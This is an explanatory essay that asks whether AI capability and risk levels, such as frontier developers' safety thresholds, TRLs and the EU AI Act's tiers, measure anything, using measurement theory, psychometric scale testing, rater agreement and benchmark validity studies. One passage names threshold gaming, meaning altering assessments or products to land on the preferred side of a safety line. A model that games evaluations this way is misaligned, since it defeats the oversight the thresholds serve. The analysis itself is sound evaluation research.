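# Capability and risk levels for AI: valid measurement or false precision?

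## What AI level schemes claim, and what an ordinal number can say

A level scheme is a set of ordered categories, each with a description, for sorting systems, models or organisations. AI has many such schemes. Developers use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, regulators to decide what a company must do, and researchers to describe how far the technology has come. Engineers had similar schemes decades earlier for space hardware and software suppliers, and later for cars.

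Each scheme assigns a number or a ranked name, and people compare the numbers, average them and base rules on them. Whether these uses are justified depends on what the levels measure, if they measure anything. The table lists the main schemes. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and OECD for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. ADeLe is a set of scales on which researchers rate both test questions and the models that answer them.

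| Scheme | What it rates | Levels | Who assigns them | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness levels | A technology's progress towards use | 9 | Project teams and reviewers | Funding and go-ahead decisions |
| Capability Maturity Model | An organisation's software process | 5 | Trained assessors | Eligibility for contracts |
| SAE driving automation levels | A vehicle's automated driving feature | 6 (0 to 5) | The manufacturer | The division of work between driver and system |
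| Levels of AGI | An AI system's performance and generality | 6 (0 to 5) | Researchers | Nothing binding |
| OECD capability indicators | The state of AI in nine domains | 5 per domain | Experts | Information for policymakers |
| ADeLe | Task demands and model abilities on 18 scales | 0 to 5+ | A language model with written rubrics | Forecasts of success on new tasks |
| Anthropic's AI safety levels | The safeguards that a model's abilities call for | Open-ended, the upper ones largely undefined | Anthropic | Security and misuse controls |
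| Anthropic's AI research threshold | Whether AI can replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress | 1 threshold | Anthropic | Tighter security, monitoring and outside review |
| OpenAI's capability levels | Dangerous abilities, by domain | 2 (High, Critical) | OpenAI | Safeguards before release or during development |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | Dangerous abilities, by domain | 1 or more per domain | Google DeepMind | Security and deployment controls |
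| EU AI Act | Uses of AI, and general-purpose models | 4 tiers and a compute threshold | Providers and regulators, under the law's categories | Anything from no new duties to a ban |

### Capability, risk and compute

The phrase "risk level" has at least three meanings. One is a capability threshold, an ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has it. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make chemical or biological weapons.

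A risk tier represents the likelihood and severity of harm, which depend on a model's abilities but also on who has access to it, what they use it for and which safeguards are in place. The EU AI Act sets its tiers largely by use, so the same model can fall in a low tier when it filters spam and in a high one when it screens job applicants.

Training-compute thresholds classify models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures: the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

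*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares thresholds based on compute, risk and capability. Compute is easy to measure but is a poor proxy for danger. Better algorithms let developers build risky systems with less compute, so a compute threshold can miss small dangerous models while evaluators have to test many large harmless ones. Explicit limits on estimated risk, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, come closest to what society cares about, but nobody yet knows how to estimate AI risks reliably. The Forum calls these limits "risk thresholds", though they are numerical ceilings and not tiers. It says most developers' frameworks use capability thresholds because they fall somewhere between the other two.

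### Describing a system and setting off an action

A level can be a measurement, which describes a system, or a decision rule, which triggers an action. We can check a measurement for accuracy, and for a decision rule we should ask whether the action happens when it should.

Most developers' schemes are meant to do both. OpenAI has described its framework as a guide for identifying progress in capability and then planning the company's response. Planning the response has become more prominent over time. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced a reduction to two levels that "map to specific operational commitments". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

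A crude rule can be useful without being an accurate measure. Suppose a developer assigns a loss of 1 to applying needless safeguards and a loss of 99 to omitting safeguards on a dangerous model. Let *p* be the probability that the model is past the threshold. Applying the safeguards has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and withholding them has an expected loss of 99*p*, so applying them is better whenever *p* exceeds 1%. The developer therefore has reason to apply the safeguards unless evidence lowers *p* below 1%, even if nobody has established that the model is past the threshold.

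Anthropic's preset capability levels worked tolerably as an internal rule but badly as a measurement that might persuade outsiders. When it announced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the levels had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It could not settle whether some models had passed them, and applied the safeguards anyway. But it wrote that the same uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

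The rule can be crude, but it still has to put cases on the right side of the threshold. A threshold that every new model crosses no longer distinguishes between them, and one that dangerous models stay below is worse than no threshold if people become less careful because of it.

### Stevens's four scales

The usual vocabulary for what numbers can represent comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation, without reaching agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that the members disagreed about the meaning of "measurement". He defined it broadly as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and classified scales by which changes to the numerals preserve what they represent. The fewer changes a scale allows,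 the more information its numbers carry.

The AI examples in the table below come from *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025). Each scale also allows the statistics of the scales listed above it.

| Scale | Harmless changes to the numbers | Statistics it adds | Familiar example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap | Counts, the commonest category | Football shirt numbers | Type of model architecture |
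| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Mean, standard deviation | Degrees Celsius | A hypothetical ability score from a statistical model of test answers |
| Ratio | *x* becomes *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) | Length | Training time, energy use |

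Stevens's test for a statistic is invariance. The median meets this test on an ordinal scale because the middle case stays in the middle however the scale is stretched without changing the order. The mean does not, because a case at the mean may not stay there.

The level schemes in this field are ordinal at best. They rank level 3 above level 2 and level 2 above level 1, but the gap between 1 and 2 need not equal the gap between 2 and 3. Training compute is the exception, since 10²⁶ operations are ten times as many as 10²⁵, but ten times the compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable or dangerous.

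### Two portfolios

Suppose two portfolios each contain two AI systems rated on a seven-level scheme. Portfolio A has one system at level 2 and one at level 7, for a mean of 4.5. Portfolio B has two systems at level 5, so its mean is higher, at 5.

We can relabel the levels without changing their order, so that level 2 stays 2, level 5 becomes 11 and level 7 becomes 22. A's mean is now 12 and B's is 11, so A leads. No system has changed, and on an ordinal scale the new labels are as legitimate as the old ones.

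The order of the means reverses because it depends on the relative sizes of two steps. If *s* is the step from level 2 to level 5 and *t* is the step from level 5 to level 7, then B's mean minus A's mean is (*s* − *t*)/2. With the original labels, *s* is 3 and *t* is 2, so B is ahead by half a point. With the new labels, *s* is 9 and *t* is 11, so B is behind by one point. Saying that B is ahead on average therefore implies that the lower step is bigger than the upper one, and nothing in an ordinal scheme supports that.

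The median does not help here, because with two systems it is the midpoint between their levels, which is the same as the mean. Stevens ruled out interpolating between ordinal values for this reason.

Some comparisons of averages hold however the levels are relabelled. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) argues that comparing averages makes sense only when one distribution dominates the other, which can be checked by counting the cases at or above each level. B has two systems at or above levels 3, 4 and 5, while A has one. At or above levels 6 and 7, A has one and B has none. Neither dominates, so the choice of labels determines which has the higher average. If A's systems were at levels 5 and 7, A would have at least as many systems as B at or above every level, and its average would be higher under any relabelling. For a regulator, the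 counts are more informative than the mean because they show that A has the only level 7 system.

Economists who study happiness surveys have worked hardest on how much this matters with real data. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, concluded that the conditions for ranking two groups by average happiness, without further assumptions, are unlikely ever to hold. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, are more optimistic. They ran experiments on how people use such scales and found that respondents space the answers almost evenly. They also reproduced 1,610 regressions from 73 published papers and tested whether relabelling the answers with different numbers could reverse the sign of an effect. About 60% of results could flip if any order-preserving relabelling was allowed, but only about 20% could flip under relabellings as mild as those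 the experiments made plausible. Relative sizes were much less robust, and the effect of unemployment compared with that of income could vary tenfold.

The lower figure is based on the experiments. Designers of an AI scheme who have no evidence about the spacing of their levels can't apply it to their scheme.

### Do the rules bind?

Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data has a "pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results, and he thought banning it would do no good. Textbooks later treated his table as a set of strict rules, and many statisticians objected.

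Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, collected the objections. In the best known, a story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, first-year students accuse a professor who sells football shirt numbers of selling them low ones. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway to test the complaint. The test is sensible because the complaint is about how low the numbers are. Velleman and Wilkinson add the example of a raffle at which tickets were handed out in order of arrival. The winning number, 126, was a label to whoever held the ticket, but a guest who looked round the room took it as an estimate of attendance. They conclude that scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) makes the related point that statistical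 methods rarely assume anything about scale type as such, so researchers do better to check the assumptions that the methods do make.

These are good arguments against forbidding calculations in advance, but they don't justify choosing portfolio B. Velleman and Wilkinson want the analyst to check, after reaching a conclusion, whether the data can plausibly support the kind of scale the conclusion requires. For the portfolios, that means giving a reason to think the step from 2 to 5 is the larger one.

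Averaging levels might also be defended as a way to predict. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces much of the dispute to people confusing two aims of measurement. Some measurement is meant to represent the world, and some is meant only to predict, which can be done well without understanding the mechanism. Even if an average of levels has no clear meaning, it might still forecast cost overruns or accidents. Its defenders would then need to show a record of accurate forecasts.

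### False precision and the five questions

False precision is reporting a result more precisely than the evidence supports. A mean level of 4.3 is falsely precise if assessors routinely differ by a whole level. An unqualified statement that a model is below a threshold is also falsely precise if the tests can't determine which side of the threshold it is on.

Numbers can also make a value judgement look more precise than it is. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a 2025 expert meeting, contrasts AI with aviation, where US regulators can ask for a chance of catastrophic failure no higher than one in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation has long records and well-understood failures to support such a figure, but AI doesn't. Participants also warned that a probability can hide how much the choice of an acceptable risk depends on values.

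Vague wording does not solve the problem of false precision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10% for how well it had quantified its thresholds, and asked it to specify phrases such as "sufficient uplift" and "severe scale". Numerical thresholds would make it easier to agree on whether a result crosses them, but would not show that they were set in the right place.

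Five questions separate these problems, and each of the schemes has to face all of them.

1. Does one property order all the cases? Perrier notes that one model may beat another on some tasks and lose on others, and then no single ranking of capability may exist. Velleman and Wilkinson have a medical parallel, in which two patients with two symptoms each get the same score and may have quite different illnesses.
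2. Do independent assessors who work from the same written descriptions give the same case the same level, more often than chance would produce?
3. What justifies the cut points? Nature seldom marks the place where one level ends and the next begins, any more than it fixes how many hot days make a heatwave, so somebody chose it and should be able to give a reason.
4. Does the level predict what people use it to predict, such as delays, accidents or misuse?
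5. How do people behave once a level has consequences? Hand observed that even a precise and well-defined proxy can distort an organisation's aims when managers use it for control, and gave school league tables as an example. With levels the particular danger is threshold gaming: changing the assessment, the description or the product so as to land on the preferred side of a line, without the change in the underlying property that the line was there to encourage.

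## How psychometrics builds and tests an ordered scale

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure mental attributes such as knowledge, ability and personality. Nobody can observe these attributes directly, so psychometricians need evidence that a score means what its users think it means. To build an ordered scale, they define the construct, write observable indicators of it and test whether the indicators form a single order. They then train raters and measure how well they agree, set cut scores that divide the scale into levels, and compare those levels with outside outcomes.

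The main reference work is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The current edition dates from 2014, and AERA and NCME have been asking members to comment on a revision. The chapter *Validity* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. On this definition, calling a test valid without naming a use is a mistake. For example, a mathematics test may be suitable for placing students in courses but not for evaluating their teachers.

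Some psychometricians find this too broad and think validity concerns only whether a test measures what it should. Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, reply that scores affect people through the actions others base on them, so those actions need supporting evidence too.

The *Standards* list five kinds of validity evidence. The first four examples below come from Sireci and Benítez and the last from the *Standards*.

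| Kind of evidence | What researchers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the items represent the construct | Reading teachers rated how well each item in an adult reading test measured its objective, and 73% of items did well enough |
| Response processes | Whether people answer in the way the designers assumed | On a question about "family", Spanish respondents thought of their wider family and Dutch respondents of their household |
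| Internal structure | Whether the items relate to each other as the theory predicts | A test of computational thinking fitted one dimension, though its theory had several |
| Relations to other variables | Whether scores go with outcomes and with other measures | Reading scores correlated at 0.73 with another reading test, and at 0.50 or less with mathematics |
| Consequences of testing | What happens when people use the scores | Testing only some subjects may lead teachers to neglect the rest |

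### Constructs and indicators

A test can go wrong by measuring only part of its construct or by also measuring something else. An anxiety test that covers only physical reactions misses the emotional side. A mathematics test with wordy questions partly measures reading. Similarly, a test of an AI model's cyberattack ability might cover finding software flaws but not exploiting them, or it might fail a capable model for formatting its answer incorrectly.

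Indicators are things an assessor can check. "Completes a two-hour task without human correction" comes close to being an indicator, but "highly autonomous" is not one. Some AI schemes, including the OECD indicators and ADeLe, put descriptions like the first into rubrics. Experts can judge whether the indicators cover the construct, but they need data to tell whether the indicators form a single order.

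### Guttman's cumulative pattern

Louis Guttman described the strictest test of order in 1950. In a Guttman scale, whoever passes a hard criterion also passes every easier one. In arithmetic, for instance, a pupil who can subtract can also add. This kind of order is implicit in most level schemes, since a level 4 system should also meet the requirements of levels 1 to 3.

Suppose assessors check six systems against five criteria, from A (the easiest) to E (the hardest), and write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

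| System | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the pattern were perfect, anyone who knew a system's total could reconstruct its row. A total of 3 would mean passes on A, B and C. System 3 has that total but failed C and passed D, which makes two errors. System 5 failed B and passed C, which makes two more. The coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the share of errors among all responses, here 1 − 4/30 = 0.87. The usual minimum is 0.90, so the criteria narrowly fail.

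They would pass under a different way of counting. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, notes that Guttman arranged the table to minimise errors. If we count only the results that would have to change to make each row cumulative, systems 3 and 5 have one error each, and reproducibility rises to 1 − 2/30 = 0.93.

The coefficient of reproducibility also overstates how well the responses fit the scale, because guessing alone would produce some of the agreement. Guessing the most common result for each criterion, without using the totals, would get 23 of the 30 responses right, or 77%. In a classroom exercise, CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, reproducibility is 0.90 but guessing alone achieves 0.60. Herbert Menzel's coefficient of scalability corrects for this by comparing the number of errors with the largest number possible given the pass rates. For the six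 systems, it is 1 − 4/7 = 0.43, well below the minimum of 0.60 to 0.65 that Menzel suggested.

Linacre's simulations show that reproducibility hardly depends on the number of cases but rises when the cases vary widely in ability. A scheme's designers could therefore make its levels look more cumulative by including some very weak systems among the strong ones.

### Rasch and other item response models

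Guttman's pattern allows no luck, yet a capable system sometimes slips on an easy task. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model in 1960 that deals in probabilities. If a system has ability θ and a criterion has difficulty *b*, the probability of a pass is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes that item half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%. A system will therefore sometimes pass a hard item and fail an easier one, so the analyst checks whether these reversals happen more often than the model predicts.

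If the data fit, the Rasch model gives the scale a unit as well as an order. The log-odds of a pass equal the system's ability minus the criterion's difficulty (θ − *b*), so the gap in log-odds between two systems is the same on every criterion. Each estimate also has a standard error. Researchers already apply the Rasch model to AI, treating language models as respondents and benchmark questions as items.

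A two-parameter model multiplies θ − *b* by a discrimination value that measures how sharply a criterion separates strong systems from weak ones. This usually fits better, but when two criteria discriminate differently, their curves cross, so one can be harder for weak systems and easier for strong ones. This is a problem for levels, because no single order of criteria then holds for every system. Models also differ in which questions they do relatively well on, so *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives each model and each question a position in a shared space. The further a model is from a question, the lower its predicted chance of success. If those distances matter much, a single ability number leaves out real differences between models.

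Before fitting a Rasch model, analysts check whether one dimension describes the data reasonably well. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports such a check on 6,245 people's responses to 14 items about computing tasks, in two subscales. In each subscale, the largest factor accounted for at least 80% of the variance and was more than ten times the size of the next. But responses to some pairs of items were more closely related than one dimension could explain. The researchers dropped an item from each suspect pair, found that their main comparisons barely changed, and kept one dimension per subscale, a judgement that readers can check.

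All of these checks need a record of which system passed which item, and total scores don't provide that. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmark developers should routinely publish these item-level results.

Rasch models for ratings with several levels can also test the levels themselves. For each pair of neighbouring levels, they estimate a threshold, the ability at which the two levels are equally likely. The thresholds should rise with the levels. Suppose the threshold between levels 1 and 2 is at −1 and the one between levels 2 and 3 is at +1. A system of ability 0 then has a 58% chance of a level 2 rating and a 21% chance of each of the others. If the two thresholds swap places, they are disordered, and the same system has a 16% chance of level 2 and a 42% chance of each of the others. Level 2 is then not the most likely rating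 at any ability.

Disordered thresholds can mean that raters can't tell the middle level from its neighbours, or that that level's description mixes two properties. Psychometricians disagree about how serious this is, since the middle level may just be rare, but it is at least a reason to reread the rubric.

### Whether raters agree

Suppose two assessors, A and B, use the same rubric to place 50 systems on three levels.

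| | B: level 1 | B: level 2 | B: level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: level 1 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| A: level 2 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| A: level 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 14 | 50 |

The two raters agree on 35 of the 50 systems, or 70%. If each had assigned the same number of systems to each level but chosen the systems at random, they would have agreed on about 34.4%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, which gives (0.70 − 0.344) / (1 − 0.344) = 0.54. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

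Plain kappa counts a disagreement between levels 1 and 3 the same as one between levels 1 and 2. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight. With linear weights, a one-level gap counts as 1 and a two-level gap counts as 2. The assessors' weighted disagreements total 16 and the total expected by chance is 42, so weighted kappa is 1 − 16/42 = 0.62. Squaring the gaps first gives 0.70. The weights bring back the problem of spacing, because linear weights assume that both steps are the same size.

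A common convention labels kappas above 0.41 "moderate" and above 0.61 "substantial", so these assessors could report either label. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) objects that the labels come from behavioural science and have no special authority in AI evaluation. Caban proposes minimums for a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 where a score decides deployment or legal compliance. These minimums are also conventions, but it makes sense to require more agreement when more depends on the result.

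Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate known problems, so the share may not hold for the whole field. Caban checked the coding by having three language models from different developers repeat it. Alpha among the four coders was 0.83 on whether a paper reported such a statistic. They agreed less on the broader question of whether each paper's statistic suited its design, and their estimates of the share that failed ranged from 61% to 84%.

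Training usually raises agreement among raters, so published agreement figures can be misleading. In *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), another chapter of the *Standards*, AERA warns that raters who had special training or helped develop the procedure may agree much better than the people who use it later. An agreement study among the designers of an AI developer's rubric would therefore be weak evidence of how well outside auditors would agree when using it.

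### Cut scores, and error near them

Psychometricians call the choice of cut scores standard setting. In the best-known procedure, the Angoff method, each judge imagines a candidate who only just deserves the level and estimates that candidate's chance of passing each item. For a five-item test, a judge might say 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 3.1. If two other judges' totals are 2.5 and 3.4, the panel's average of 3.0 becomes the provisional cut score.

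In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie recommend panels of 10 to 15 trained judges and advise against more than three or four levels, because finer levels become hard to tell apart. Policymakers may then move the cut score, for example if they think failing a deserving student is worse than passing an undeserving one. Zieky and Perie acknowledge that no "true" cut score exists for the judges to discover. In *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, Stone likewise calls standard setting an evaluative decision that measurement can only assist.

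The Angoff method suits schools because teachers have taught many borderline pupils. Judges have much less experience with an AI model that is only just able to help someone build a weapon, so their estimates would probably be less reliable.

Even a well-chosen cut leaves doubtful cases. For example, a system with an estimated score of 48 and a standard error of 5 is (50 − 48)/5 = 0.4 standard errors below a cut of 50. If errors follow a normal distribution and we know nothing else about the system, its true value has about a 34% chance of being above the cut.

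How far below the cut an estimate must be for a developer to forgo safeguards depends on the consequences of error. The earlier rule requires safeguards unless the chance that the model is past the threshold is under 1%. Under that rule, the estimate would have to be about 2.3 standard errors below the cut, at roughly 38.

The chapter on reliability recommends reporting the standard error near the cut, since errors elsewhere rarely change a classification. It also recommends measuring decision consistency, which is how often repeat tests would give the same classification. Suppose the cut is 50 and the standard error is 5. If a system's true value is 48, two independent tests give the same classification about 55% of the time. If its true value is 35, they agree more than 99% of the time.

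### Uneven profiles

Most level schemes combine several criteria, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the cut scores. A conjunctive rule requires a system to meet every criterion, while a compensatory rule lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another. For example, one system might score 5, 5 and 1 on three criteria and another 3, 3 and 3. Only the second would meet a conjunctive rule requiring at least 3 on every criterion, and only the first would meet a compensatory rule requiring an average of at least 3.5.

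Averaging assumes that a point on one criterion is worth a point on another, which ordinal ratings can't establish. A conjunctive rule, which requires a system to pass every criterion, needs only a cutoff on each one, but it is sensitive to measurement error. If a system meets five criteria and each test detects this 90% of the time, independently, the system passes all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Such misses are the safer error when the level is a qualification, but when it marks a dangerous ability, they leave too many systems below the threshold.

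The right rule for combining scores depends on how the skills contribute to an attack. A conjunctive rule, which requires a minimum score on every skill, is reasonable if an attacker needs all the skills and can't get any of them elsewhere. If people can supply what the model lacks, a system scoring 5, 5 and 1 on three skills may be much more dangerous than one scoring 3 on each.

### Outside outcomes

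The chapter on validity distinguishes predictive studies, which compare scores with later outcomes, from concurrent studies, which collect both at about the same time. A predictive study is closer to what a regulator needs, but it takes longer, and AI models may be out of date before the study ends.

Accurate prediction doesn't justify every use of a score. The chapter describes a school district that tests children before kindergarten and turns away the low scorers. The scores may accurately predict who will struggle, but those children may also gain the most from attending. To defend the policy, the district would need evidence that children below the cut do better elsewhere. Similarly, a developer who shows that a threshold identifies dangerous models has not yet shown that the safeguards it triggers reduce the danger.

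Under the *Standards*, the bad consequences of using a test count against an interpretation's validity when they stem from a flaw in the measurement, such as leaving out part of the construct. Other bad consequences may be good reasons to stop using the test without making the interpretation invalid.

### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that researchers who follow this procedure build instruments to measure ability without first finding out whether ability is a quantity, with differences that add up as lengths do. In his view, most psychologists assume that it is, and Stevens's broad definition of measurement helped them avoid the question.

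Perrier wants to bring representational measurement theory into AI evaluation. In this theory, a scale must map relations in the world onto relations between numbers. If the relation is "at least as capable as", one system's number should be at least as high as another's exactly when the first system is at least as capable. The numbers then order the systems by capability, provided the relation satisfies axioms such as transitivity.

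Showing that a scale measures a quantity takes more than showing that it puts systems in order, but the claim is testable in principle. Suppose pass rates rise with the sum of a system's ability and a task's easiness. Call three systems' abilities *a*, *b* and *c*, and three tasks' easiness *x*, *y* and *z*. If *a* + *y* ≥ *b* + *x* and *b* + *z* ≥ *c* + *y*, adding the two inequalities gives *a* + *z* ≥ *c* + *x*. An analyst can search a table of pass rates for sets of systems and tasks that break this rule. If violations are common, ability and easiness do not simply add.

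Defenders of psychometrics reply that the Rasch model already assumes this additive structure, so checking the model's fit tests that assumption, at least jointly with its other assumptions. Michell has a good answer, which is that the model gets its unit from the randomness in the responses. Without that randomness, the data form a perfect Guttman pattern, which contains only an order. It would be odd if we learned less about a real quantity from cleaner data. A more pragmatic defense is Hand's point about measurement for prediction, that a scale can predict well whether or not the attribute is quantitative.

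Both replies give little support for averaging AI levels, because the levels' designers have seldom fitted a model or collected a record of predictions. Designers who claim only that their levels are ordered avoid most of Michell's criticism, but they still have to show that the order exists.

### Validity studies of AI benchmarks

Much of the evidence for a model's level comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method. Researchers have recently begun to examine benchmarks by psychometric standards. In the largest review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts read papers on 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty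 estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Agreement between reviewers was imperfect, with a mean kappa of 0.52 on 46 papers that two of them read. The broad findings are probably still reliable, but small differences between the percentages may not be meaningful.

AI safety benchmarks that grade the severity of harm often give little justification for their levels. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied wholly or mainly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for them, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their designers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

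In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that had problems with saturation or answer formats, and tested whether benchmarks of the same concept ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly did. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities.

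Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they shared a label. Some seemed to measure capability rather than safety. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question, for example, is which of two gym-goers is strong when this isn't in the text, and a model can get it wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept did.

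These results make a rough single order of general capability look plausible, but not a single order of safety, particularly since models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. Any overall safety rank would depend on how its designer weighed these two abilities. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement may reflect a concept with several parts rather than bad tests.

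Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor behind benchmark scores is often a proxy for model size. This complicates the idea of a single order of capability and is a problem for factor studies that bear on schemes such as Levels of AGI. Some overlap is expected because size helps to produce capability, but a factor that only tracks size adds little information beyond the parameter count.

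Designers of AI agent tests may use language models to write the tasks, simulate the users and judge the results, and each stage can add errors. Caban cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven, including a set of airline bookings in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. Caban also proposes multiplying the validity that survives each stage. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban is right to warn that errors accumulate, but the percentages are illustrative, and Caban could not estimate the judging stage for any of the five benchmark configurations examined, so a published "validity score" from this formula would be falsely precise.

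More testing alone may not settle what the scores mean. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers need a theory of how each capability relates to other capabilities and to test results. They could then predict which benchmarks a model with better reasoning should improve on and which it should not. If the predictions were wrong, they could reject the theory or the benchmark.

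## Technology readiness levels

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate how close a technology is to working in its intended setting. The scale runs from level 1, where a scientific principle has been observed, to level 9, where a system has worked in actual use. NASA developed it in the 1970s to compare the maturity of spacecraft components. The US Department of Defense later adopted it to judge whether weapons programmes should proceed, and the European Union adopted it to decide which projects could apply for research money.

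### From spacecraft components to research grants

*From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces the idea to 1969, when NASA's planners wanted to check whether the technology for a space station was ready. The first published version, in 1989, had seven levels. NASA had begun to develop technologies before any mission required them, and mission managers needed to know how thoroughly the developers had tested them. John Mankins of NASA added two levels soon afterwards, and in 1995 he described all nine with examples.

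| Level | What the developers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles hold |
| 2 | The principles have a possible application |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the concept |
| 4 | A component works in the laboratory |
| 5 | A component works in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype system or subsystem works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype system works in the operational environment |
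| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests |
| 9 | The finished system has worked on real missions |

A relevant environment reproduces the conditions that matter, as a vacuum chamber does for space.

In the 1989 version of the scale, electronics could fly at level 5, after ground tests, while propulsion systems needed at least level 6 and preferably level 7. NASA therefore did not assume that a given level meant the same risk for every technology.

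The scale reached the Department of Defense through the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. In 1999 the GAO reviewed weapons programmes, some of which had run far over budget. The Comanche helicopter, for example, had taken about twice the planned time and money. The GAO found that programmes had taken on technologies at anything from level 2 to level 9, and that developing the immature ones further caused most of the extra cost and delay. It recommended that programmes accept only technologies at level 7 or above. The department has required TRLs in new procurement programmes since 2001, according to *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015).

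The European Space Agency adopted the scale in the mid-2000s. In 2011 an expert group drawn from large industrial firms recommended it for all EU research and development. Many calls for proposals under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, specified the levels at which projects should start and finish. A call on paper-based electronics, for instance, was for projects that would start at TRL 3 and aim for TRL 5.

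Héder argues that the scale lost much of its content as it moved from NASA to the EU. NASA and the Department of Defense had detailed assessment guides and used assessors from outside the development team. The EU published a one-line definition of each level and no guide for most fields. NASA's early and later research programmes overlapped by two levels, so a technology could move gradually from one to the other, whereas EU calls set hard boundaries.

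Later steps on the scale also tend to cost much more than earlier ones. At NASA, costs multiplied at nearly every step from TRL 3 to TRL 8, and a Boeing scientist found that most of the company's projects reached TRL 6 before it had committed 10% of their total funds. Yet an EU scheme for taking technologies from TRL 6 to TRL 9 offered at most €3 million per project, about as much as other EU schemes gave for lower levels. Such budgets make sense only if every step costs roughly the same.

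The expert group also seemed to expect nearly every good idea to reach the market, whereas NASA regularly ended early-stage projects to make room for new ones. Héder calculates that if only 10% of technologies dropped out at each of the eight steps, 43% would get from level 1 to level 9.

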